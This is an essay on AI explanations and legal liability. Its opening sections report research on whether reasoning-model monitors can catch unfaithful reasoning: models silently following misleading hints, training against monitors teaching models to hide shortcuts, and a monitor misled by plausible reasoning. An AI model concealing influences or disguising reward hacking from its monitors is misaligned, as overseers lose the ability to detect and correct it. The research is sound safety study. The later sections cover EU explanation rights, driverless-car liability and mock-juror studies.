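Other tests check whether the written steps affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) counted the steps that did so in 100 examples. Adding a cue that suggested an answer sharply reduced the number of these steps, even in the 37 examples where the model had given that answer without the cue. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared pairs of responses in which a model reached opposite answers to the same question. The step-by-step reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs that reached the same answer, and only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly with its answer. This comparison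 is weaker evidence than the hint tests, because two texts about the same facts always share much of their wording.

### When the reasoning has to appear on the page

Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model can hide a hint's influence only if it can use the hint without writing anything down. They tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, extended the test to eleven models from six families. Each model got 60 hard science questions that it usually answered correctly, with hints that pointed to wrong answers. A simple hint gave the wrong answer in a tag beside the question, while a complex hint gave a rule that the model had to work through to identify the wrong answer.

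All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance, and many did so without mentioning the hints in their reasoning. GPT-5.5 silently followed simple hints 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answers without a hint, while for two other models the excess was only 3 points. With complex hints, the excess fell close to zero for most models but was still 17 points for Qwen3.5-122B, which had a different kind of complex hint from the others. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but its reasoning almost always mentioned them. The experiment can't show whether the other models ignored the complex hints because they could not decode them or because writing out the steps made them less likely to use them.

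How often a model followed hints was a poor predictor of how often it left them out of its reasoning. Suppose model A follows 40% of incorrect hints and doesn't mention a quarter of the ones it follows, while model B follows 15% and doesn't mention four fifths. Over 100 questions, A makes 40 errors and B makes 15, but someone who reads the reasoning would catch 30 of A's errors and only 3 of B's. That leaves 10 undetected errors from A and 12 from B.

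Training can turn a model like A into one like B. Dhoot and colleagues compared published stages of one open model, OLMo-3. After training on example answers, the model followed hints most often, and its reasoning was most open about doing so. The next stage, which trains a model towards preferred answers, made it follow fewer hints but conceal more of them, and its reasoning tended to derive the hinted answer as if independently. The study covered one model family, so other training methods may have different effects.

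The protection that Emmons and colleagues described also depends on the model. Writing out the steps improved GPT-5.5's accuracy on multi-digit multiplication by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12, so GPT-5.5 relies much more on written steps for the same problems. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI researchers who studied the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found that newer ones increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out the intermediate steps. Greater ability, design choices and the wish to save computing costs all contribute to this. Dhoot and colleagues found that models often wrote out the decoding even when they could have done it silently, but a habit that comes from training may disappear with different training.

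### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Bowen Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that penalizing a model when a monitor finds misbehavior in its reasoning can teach it to disguise the reasoning while it continues to misbehave. The penalty is meant to discourage shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended, but a model can also avoid the penalty by not mentioning them. In a hypothetical case, a model takes 30 shortcuts in 100 tasks and mentions 20 of them. If it takes 28 after this training and mentions 8, the shortcuts a reader can see have fallen by 60%, while the unmentioned ones have doubled from 10 to 20.

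Google avoids training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, to keep those monitors useful, according to a safety report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. OpenAI also has a rule against grading a model's written reasoning, but broke it by accident while training several models of the GPT-5 series. SDP Noticias' *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos* reports that the accident affected under 0.6% of the samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that OpenAI found no significant loss in its ability to monitor the models. This does not refute Google's concern, since a small amount of the wrong incentive may do little harm. But OpenAI had to test its models to learn that it could still monitor them, and a hospital or court that buys a model usually does not know how its developer trained the reasoning.

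Training can also make models more likely to disclose what influenced them. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe how researchers at the company Scale trained models to state when a cue in the question had influenced them. When the researchers later rewarded these models for following misleading cues, the models followed the cues but almost always said so. Models without the earlier training concealed the cue most of the time.

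Reasoning that seems honest can still mislead a checker. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra for rule violations. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the other model's actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of cases or an explanation, and other researchers have found settings where reading the reasoning helps. The monitor may have dismissed real violations because the reasoning gave a plausible account of them, and a human supervisor might make the same mistake.

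### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their choices and instead offer whatever cause seems plausible. A model does something close to this when a hint gives it an answer and it then writes a derivation of that answer.

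Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed in 2005 that people will defend choices they did not make. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, many gave reasons for the choice, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had. Researchers call this choice blindness.

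These experiments involve trivial choices, whereas a judge or doctor has training and more time. They are also only loosely comparable to the hint tests on models. A student who copied an answer from a note beside the exam question would know they had done so, so the hint tests may reveal a failure that is rare in people. A fair comparison would give people the same questions and hints and ask them to write out their reasoning.

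A rule that predicts an expert's decisions well need not be the rule the expert used, which makes it hard to infer reasons from past decisions. Manchanda and colleagues looked for all the short decision trees that reproduced individual Texas magistrates' bail rulings about equally well. They found 1,188 for one magistrate and 27 for another.

### What a human explanation is still good for

A judge's stated reason can be useful even if it doesn't truly report what went on in the judge's mind. An appeal court can overturn a ruling because its stated reason is wrong in law, whatever the real motive was. A stated reason also commits the judge to treating similar cases alike. If a judge refuses bail because the defendant missed two earlier hearings, the next defendant with two missed hearings can demand the same treatment, and one with none can point out the difference. When a doctor accused of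 negligence is cross-examined, a lawyer can ask follow-up questions and compare each answer with the records and the doctor's earlier statements. Lying in court is a crime, which gives witnesses a reason to be careful.

Some tests of a person's reasons also work on a machine, and one is easier to run. An engineer can rerun a loan model with a higher income and see whether it still refuses the loan, which a lawyer can't do with a judge. Consistency over thousands of cases is also easy to check. Holding a model to its reasons is harder, because the reason a language model writes for one case places no limit on its output in the next, and the model faces no penalty if the reason is false. Only the organisation that uses the system can be bound by the reason. Courts could treat a bank's automated explanation as the bank's own statement, and hold the bank to it when another customer brings the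 same facts.

### Whether high-stakes decisions need interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, rather than opaque models with explanations added afterwards. Such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it reproduced the original model in every case, people could use it instead of the model. If it matches the model's output in 90% of cases, it gives a wrong account of the decision for at least one person in ten. Rudin also holds that when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and previous convictions, readable models usually predict about as well as complex ones.

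One of Rudin's examples uses three rules to predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check whether the court has the number of offences right, and a critic can see that the rule treats young men more harshly than young women and object. Neither can do so with COMPAS. Manchanda and colleagues also argue that courts should avoid complicated or proprietary formulas, because such formulas raise constitutional concerns and nobody has shown them to be better.

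The philosopher Alex John London replied, also in 2019, that demanding explanations in medicine can lead to deaths. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium still helps people with bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. Trials have also refuted many persuasive theories about how treatments worked. London therefore thinks that doctors should ask whether careful testing has shown a system to be accurate for a defined use, and that a system that passes can be acceptable even if nobody can understand how it works.

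Rudin and London disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they have different kinds of evidence in mind. London's standard requires outcomes that someone can check, as in the Swedish screening trial. Courts mostly lack such outcomes because of selective labels, so accuracy is harder to prove there and a readable rule is worth more. Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for short files of facts and weaker for scans, where complex networks have brought the largest gains.

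They do disagree about distribution shift, which a trial at one hospital can't rule out at the next. Someone who can see that a sepsis model uses antibiotic orders can predict, before any patient is harmed, that it will help little where doctors order antibiotics early. London would test the model again at each hospital. Retesting worked for the sepsis model, but only after hundreds of hospitals had installed it.

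Cofone and Strandburg argue that opacity is partly a choice by whoever chooses the system. They treat the public as the principal and the bank, employer or agency as its agent in what economists call a principal-agent problem, where one party acts for another who can't fully observe what it does. On this view, the agent decides which kind of model to use and what to disclose, so opacity can serve its interests. Cofone and Strandburg add that an explainable model is often only slightly less accurate, and that the agent can still disclose a lot about even the most complex system, such as its objective and the nature of its training data.

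Most claims that disclosure would let people game a system are doubtful. Applicants can game a system only if it uses an imperfect measure based on something they can easily change without becoming more deserving. Nobody can change their age or criminal record, so a court could publish Rudin's three rules without this risk. Trade secrecy is easier to justify for companies that sell systems commercially, but its usual limits don't work here. Competitors can usually buy a rival's machine and take it apart, but they can't easily do the same with a lender's system, because its decisions are scattered among thousands of customers.

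One proposal is to require further disclosure based on the pattern of errors. If mistakes fall much more heavily on one social group, or mostly in one direction, the law should presume that the organisation must explain itself, and the organisation may then rebut the presumption. A lender, for example, loses far more on a default than on turning away a good customer, so it may accept a rule that wrongly refuses many people, who bear most of the harm.

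This is a sensible trigger because organisations can publish error rates without revealing how a system works. But lopsided errors can be legitimate, as in cancer screening, where a miss is worse than a false alarm. Selective labels are a greater obstacle because they hide a lender's wrongful refusals, the errors that matter most to the people it turned away. A person also cannot learn from error patterns why the system refused them.

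### The right to an explanation in EU law

The EU's data protection regulation restricts some solely automated decisions and gives the people affected by them a right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disputed for years whether this meant an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system.

The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency's automated assessment rated the customer's finances as too weak. The customer asked how the agency had reached that result, and the agency resisted, citing trade secrets.

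The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible so that people can contest the decision. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The court also held that a company claiming trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case. National law can't impose a general ban on access.

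The ruling deals with all three of Burrell's sources of opacity. A judge or regulator can examine what a company keeps secret, and the plain-language requirement helps readers without expertise. For complexity, the court suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is the input test again, and a company can use it even for a neural network that nobody understands. If an agency tells a customer that another €300 of monthly income would have changed the outcome, anyone with access to the system can rerun the case and check.

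Such an explanation can be true but incomplete. Many changes might have reversed the refusal, and the company chooses which to report. It may mention income and leave out that a different postcode would also have been enough. A regulator could find this out by rerunning the case with several changes, but a customer with only the letter could not.

Many injuries also fall outside the right. A patient whose radiologist used software to read a scan has usually not received a solely automated decision, and a pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi is unlikely to count as the subject of one. To find out how the system worked, they have to bring a claim for damages, in which a court may order disclosure or presume a defect that is too hard to prove.

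## What courts, statutes and mock jurors do with a good safety record

A company whose driverless taxi injures someone may have an excellent safety record over millions of journeys, but the court has to decide whether one act or design wrongfully caused that injury. A surgeon with the lowest death rate in the country still has to pay for leaving a clamp inside a patient, however many lives the surgeon has saved in other operations.

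The record is also weak evidence of who caused a particular crash. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have 1,000 crashes over a certain distance and cause 500 of them, while a driverless fleet has 180 over the same distance and causes 90. The fleet is much safer, but it caused half of its crashes, just as the humans did. If it had caused only 20 of the 180, the company could fairly cite that small share, but the low total still wouldn't help it. The car's recordings will usually be better evidence than any statistic.

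An error doesn't prove carelessness either. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, some missed abnormalities are understandable and others are negligent, and the difference is hard to explain to a jury. The radiologist Leonard Berlin observed that lay people who can see an abnormality once it is pointed out are reluctant to excuse a trained specialist who missed it.

The comparison with the surgeon fits software less well. A surgeon who leaves a clamp behind has failed to operate as intended, whereas a taxi does what its software makes every copy do in the same situation, and the company chose that software for its effect on all journeys. Suppose a change to the software would prevent 4 of the fleet's 20 injuries but cause 10 new ones. The change would have spared those 4 victims, but the company was right not to make it. If courts looked only at the crash in front of them, the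 company could be liable whichever version it chose.

### Where a record counts

For this reason, many American courts weigh a design's risks and benefits over all its uses. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, an alternative design is not good enough if it would have prevented the injury in question but added equal or greater dangers elsewhere. Crash totals are relevant, but courts compare the design with another feasible design, not with human drivers. Waymo's taxis had 182 injury crashes, about 841 fewer than human drivers would have had. If a cheap software change would have prevented 2 of those 182 without causing others, leaving it out could still be a defect.

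Victims can also use aggregate safety figures. Trial Magazine, which American plaintiffs' lawyers read, advises those suing carmakers for leaving out collision-avoidance technology to present evidence that the crashes, injuries and deaths such systems prevent far outweigh the cost of installing them.

Punitive damages punish a defendant's conduct instead of compensating the victim, so it matters what the company knew and what precautions it took. A company with a good record can argue that it took safety seriously. That argument is much weaker if the company knew about the specific fault and did not fix it.

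A safety record counts most in licensing, because a regulator has to decide about all of a system's future journeys. Even there, regulators look at more than injuries. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send a driverless-car company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule, such as by passing a stopped school bus. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles considers these notices when it decides on permits. The department's November ban on Waymo's freeway driving did not depend on an injury either.

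### Older cars without new features, and newer cars with better totals

*Autonomous Vehicles, Technological Progress, and the Scope Problem in Products Liability* (Lemann, 2019) describes a similar reluctance to decide liability by overall safety in the history of lawsuits over car design. American courts have generally refused to hold carmakers liable just because an older, more dangerous car lacked the latest safety feature. They have also refused to excuse a newer car just because it was safer overall.

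*Geier v. American Honda* is a famous example of a claim about a missing feature. Alexis Geier sued Honda for not putting a driver's airbag in her 1987 Accord, which had seat belts, after it hit a tree in 1992. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000 by five votes to four. It did so on the narrow ground that federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers introduce airbags gradually, and a duty under state law to install one would have conflicted with that policy.

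In *Dawson v. Chrysler*, the carmaker defended its design on overall safety and lost. A police officer's Dodge Monaco slid off a wet road in New Jersey and hit a steel pole sideways, paralysing the officer. The officer's lawyers argued that a stiffer frame would have kept the pole out. Chrysler replied that a car body that gives way absorbs the impact and protects people better in most other crashes. The jury found the car defective, and in 1980 a federal appeals court let an award of about $2 million stand. The judges worried that another jury might hold Chrysler liable for a frame that was too stiff.

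If Chrysler was right about the other crashes, the jury penalised it for a choice that protected more people than it harmed. Lemann accepts that product liability law sometimes produces inefficient outcomes, but holds that in such cases it gives redress to people wronged by a defective product. This is a good answer to a company that admits a defect but argues that its overall safety record excuses it. It doesn't settle whether Chrysler's frame was defective, which depended partly on how the frame performed in other kinds of crashes.

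Lemann applies the same reasoning to the four deaths that autonomous vehicles had caused by 2019. An ordinary car is not defective for relying on a human driver, and a driverless car should have no immunity when its defects injure someone. On this view, a victim does not have to prove that a human driver would have avoided the injury, which would be impossible to prove.

### The European Union

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report to the European Commission by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, addresses what machines should be compared with once they outperform people. In most countries employers are liable for the wrongs of their staff (vicarious liability). The report proposes that an organisation using an autonomous machine in place of a person should be liable to the same extent. But an employer is often liable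 only if the employee misbehaved, so a court needs a standard for the machine's behaviour.

The group proposed using the human standard at first and, once machines prevent harm better than people, comparing the machine with others that the organisation could be expected to use. In one of its examples, misconduct is easy to establish if a surgical robot makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have made. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would have made, the court should ask whether the hospital ought to have bought a better robot, just as it might ask about a better X-ray machine.

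Under this rule, a machine that outperforms humans on average must meet a higher standard instead of being excused. Suppose surgeons harm 4% of patients, a hospital's robot harms 2%, and another robot the hospital could reasonably have bought harms 1%. A patient harmed by the hospital's robot probably faced a lower risk than with a surgeon, but may still have a claim. The experts called this rule the most convincing answer but reached no final conclusion.

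The EU has since rewritten its product liability rules. Directive 2024/2853 covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must put it into national law. Under the directive, software counts as a product, including software used over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

A product must now provide the safety that the law requires as well as the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the product is presented, how people will foreseeably use it, and the effect of any ability to keep learning. An older product is not defective merely because a better one exists, which matches the American attitude to older cars. The directive has no exemption for products that are safer than people. A manufacturer could argue that its record shows what safety the public may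 expect, but a person may also be entitled to expect that a taxi will not drive into a closed lane, however rarely it crashes elsewhere.

Statistics can also count against a manufacturer. In 2015, in a case about Boston Scientific heart devices, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a group of such devices has a potential defect, a court may treat any one of them as defective without proof that it was faulty. That reasoning could apply well to software, because every copy is the same.

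The rules on evidence help claimants who cannot see how a system works. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. A low crash rate would be a poor rebuttal, since it does not explain what happened in the particular case.

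A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its own later updates introduce. If Waymo's taxis had been subject to the directive, this rule would have covered the August 2025 software release that led them to pass school buses. But only individuals can claim, and not for purely financial loss, so someone wrongly refused a loan because of a credit score has no claim under the directive.

National versions of the directive may differ. By June 2026, Hungary had adopted its law and ten other countries had published drafts, according to a commentary on Mondaq. The directive does not define terms such as "obvious malfunction", and under the Swedish draft's interpretation, the presumptions in practice reverse the burden of proof. Countries may also choose whether a company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the science of the time. Finland plans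 to refuse this defence, while Germany and Sweden plan to keep it. The choice matters for learned systems because their faults can be very hard to find in advance. The 2019 experts wanted to rule out the defence wherever a company could predict that unforeseen developments might occur.

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. A patient who sues a hospital for using a system carelessly therefore still depends on national negligence rules.

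### The United Kingdom

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than the average of all drivers and harder to measure. It applies to licensing and does not decide whether an injured person receives compensation.

Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim has to show that the vehicle caused the accident, but not that it was defective or that anybody was careless. The fleet's safety record therefore does not affect the victim's claim, although it will affect the price of the insurance.

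Other products fall under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which has the same basic test of defect as the EU's old directive. English judges have sometimes treated an average as the main issue. In *Gee v. DePuy* (2018), patients claimed that a metal hip joint was defective because it failed too often. All artificial hips eventually wear out, so one failed joint proved little. The High Court compared the joint's failure rate with those of similar products, the same kind of comparison as in the 2019 experts' proposal. The patients lost because they could not prove that the rate was abnormally high.

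On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on the 1987 Act. Its *Product liability* page lists provisional proposals to treat software and AI systems as products however a company supplies them, give courts a clearer framework for deciding what is defective, and allow a rebuttable presumption of defect in cases with exceptional problems of evidence. The proposals are not yet law. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the final report should follow late that year.

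### The United States

The US has no federal statute on liability for driverless cars, so victims rely on state law, mostly on negligence and defective products. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require manufacturers to submit detailed safety cases but would not protect them from ordinary lawsuits, according to Greenberg Traurig.

Many states have decided who counts as the driver when no human is driving. In Florida it is the driving system, while in Georgia it is the person who causes the vehicle to travel with the system switched on. These rules mainly settle who has to obey the traffic laws and who gets the ticket, but not necessarily who pays for an injury, since software has no money and nobody can sue it.

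A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives, *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 2069 & 2208*, tried to deal with both. The system would count as the driver, without becoming a legal person, and the vehicle's owner would be responsible for any resulting civil liability. In a negligence case, the court would ask whether the system had driven as a careful and prudent driver would have in the same or similar circumstances. This applies the argument from the single act, because the test concerns the system's behaviour on that occasion and does not obviously take its crash rate into account. The bill might also make a private owner pay for a software fault that the owner could not have discovered.

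The House passed the bill in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Establishes provisions relating to autonomous vehicles*, and a Senate committee was taking comments on it in April. The Reason Foundation, which favours free markets, opposed the bill's liability rules in *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). It argued that judges can adapt ordinary law to driverless cars, and that legislators should wait until lawsuits reveal a gap. It cited the large reductions in insurance claims that Swiss Re and Waymo had found as a reason to leave the law alone, not to grant an exemption. The weakness of this advice is that any gap would harm the first victims before legislators fixed it.

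### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict involving automated driving concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that could keep a car in its lane and adjust its speed but had to be supervised by a person. In April 2019 George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was seriously injured.

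In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and the driver 67%. The Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and that the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The company argues that the driver's recklessness caused the crash. The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that safety claims about Autopilot had misled McGee and that defects in the car contributed (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to overturn the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ.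 To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

Outside groups have used the case to argue about safety and innovation more generally. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups asked the court not to create a duty to fit cars with features that are not standard, an argument close to Lemann's point about older cars. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability encourages companies to make safer products.

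The punitive award may be the most vulnerable part of the verdict against Tesla. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve it. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million based on Tesla's share.

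The verdict is a poor guide to what a jury would decide in a case about a driverless taxi. There would be no inattentive driver to take two thirds of the blame, and the company could not say that a human was supposed to be watching. Passengers, unlike Tesla's drivers, would not have to understand the system's limits.

### How people blame driverless cars

Lawsuits over new technology take time to appear. In Cook County, Illinois, the first malpractice suit over ultrasound came more than ten years after doctors began to use it, and the first over MRI four years after, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. Because there are few verdicts on AI, researchers ask members of the public to judge invented cases.

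Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave people short stories about a driving mistake that caused a crash. Some participants read that a human made the mistake, and others that a machine made the same one. Participants blamed the machine more in both the first study (198 people) and the second (317 people), though the second study's result was inconclusive for simple driving situations.

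The difference in blame between humans and machines was small, and the difficulty of the situation mattered much more. On a scale of 0 to 100, average blame in the second study was about 73 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants therefore made allowances for machine errors in hard cases, much as a court would.

These participants had expected mistakes slightly more often from the machine than from the human, which does not fit the idea that people blame machines for falling short of high expectations. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard even when they consider the machines less competent, although the study's data neither confirm nor refute this.

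The gap in blame between human and machine drivers also depends on the manoeuvre. Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, ran three experiments in which a human or a machine might depart from normal driving to avoid danger or help traffic flow. People blamed the machine more than the human for the same illegal manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line. For legal manoeuvres, the difference depended on how urgent the situation was. If jurors reason the same way, a company has a motive to program its cars to obey every rule, even when breaking one would be safer.

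Studies disagree about whom people blame when a person and a machine share control. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes research in which people blamed the human more than the car. In the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, the system and its manufacturer got more of the blame. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a study of 250 people, found that participants blamed drivers even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. Small differences between the scenarios may explain the disagreement, and a real jury hears weeks of evidence about who did what.

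People may also blame a company for crashes that its car did not cause. In a study whose abstract is on the website of PAVE, which promotes public education about automated vehicles, people noticed that the passenger had no control of the car, then imagined that a human in control would have done better. This could matter a lot to Waymo, because other drivers probably cause most of its rear-end crashes.

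Jurors can't make the machine itself pay, so they have to assign some of its blame to others. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 American participants divided the fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a scam with a cloned voice. In the first round, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that the system was not a legal person and could not be at fault, and asked the participants to divide the fault again.

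Participants moved some of the blame from the AI to the person who had used it and some to the victim, instead of putting it all on the company that had deployed the AI. This happened in between 27% and 73% of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the calculation. If a victim has lost $100,000 and a juror moves 10 percentage points of fault from the AI to the victim, the victim gets $90,000 under the rule in most American states, and nothing in the few states where any fault on the victim's side bars a claim.

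Nguyen and colleagues also taught some participants an all-or-nothing rule like this and showed them how each division of fault would change the money. Few changed their division enough to cross a threshold. Those who did gave other reasons, so a judge could not easily tell from their explanations that the rule had influenced them.

### Doctors who follow or overrule AI

In medicine the defendant is usually a person, and the AI's advice is evidence of whether that person took reasonable care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. In different versions of the case, an AI system had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. The analysis included about 1,350 American adults, who rated from 1 to 7 whether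 a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and extended it to Germany (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They also surveyed German doctors, because a court-appointed medical expert usually has the most influence on the verdict in Germany.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
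|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Every group gave the lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to use the standard dose, departing from both the machine and normal practice. When the advice was unusual, a doctor gained little or nothing by rejecting it and giving the standard dose. These ratings cast doubt on legal scholars' fear that doctors would be safer if they ignored unusual advice.

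Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in the first study to 0.71 in the second. The samples came from different survey companies, so differences between the participants may explain part of the drop. German doctors rated an unusual dose given on the AI's advice as highly as the standard dose, but only 248 took part, all from four university hospitals.

Radiologists face a stronger version of this pressure. In an experiment reported in *Fault Lines* (Garris, 2025), more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it.

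When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third once they learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. An average like this helps correct for hindsight. Suppose a program flags 100 of 1,000 scans and only 10 of those have a bleed. A radiologist who dismisses a flag is then rejecting advice that is wrong nine times out of ten, but a juror who hears only about the one scan where the flag was right can't know that.

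The order of work also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by the same team, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI warning. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty if the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the warning. Only 53% did if the radiologist had read it both before and after the warning, which made the radiologist look careful but did not help the patient.

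Such verdicts would give doctors a reason to agree with the system. If the system is very accurate, this might reduce errors, because reviewers are often bad at choosing which cases to overrule. But it would also discourage doctors from overruling the system when they have information about the patient that the system lacks, and hospitals keep a doctor in charge partly to make those corrections. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, adds that doctors who are afraid to contradict a false alarm will send healthy people for unnecessary tests.

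### Bias against machines, or a response to real differences

The law professor Andrew Keane Woods argued in *Robophobia* (2022) that people have a harmful bias against machines, tolerating enormous risks from other people but almost none from machines, and often preferring a human who performs worse. If Woods is right, juries will punish companies for systems that save lives.

Psychologists have found something similar in forecasting. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion, but it is not universal. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people often gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Mock jurors did not judge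 doctors harshly for following AI either. Tobia and colleagues report that their participants gave the two highest ratings to doctors who had accepted the AI's advice, although it had turned out to be wrong for the patient.

Dislike of machines may not be the only reason people blame driverless cars more. They may also associate a driverless car with a company rather than an individual driver. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test whether people blame a driverless taxi company more than a large company that employs human taxi drivers. If people blamed both equally, the supposed bias against machines would largely be a higher standard for corporations.

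A machine's mistake is also stronger evidence of future danger. When a human driver goes through a closed lane, other drivers are no more dangerous than before, but when a Waymo does it, more than 4,000 other cars may have the same fault. It is therefore reasonable to react more strongly to the Waymo's mistake when deciding whether to let the fleet keep driving. But the other cars are irrelevant to whether the Waymo drove carelessly on that occasion, so blaming it more on that question is a mistake. Participants in the experiments gave a single blame score, so the results can't show which question they were answering.

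## Which liability rule suits a system that is safer than people

Legislators can change the rules that courts now apply, and legal scholars have proposed several new ones for machines that do less harm than people. How good each proposal looks depends largely on what liability is meant to achieve.

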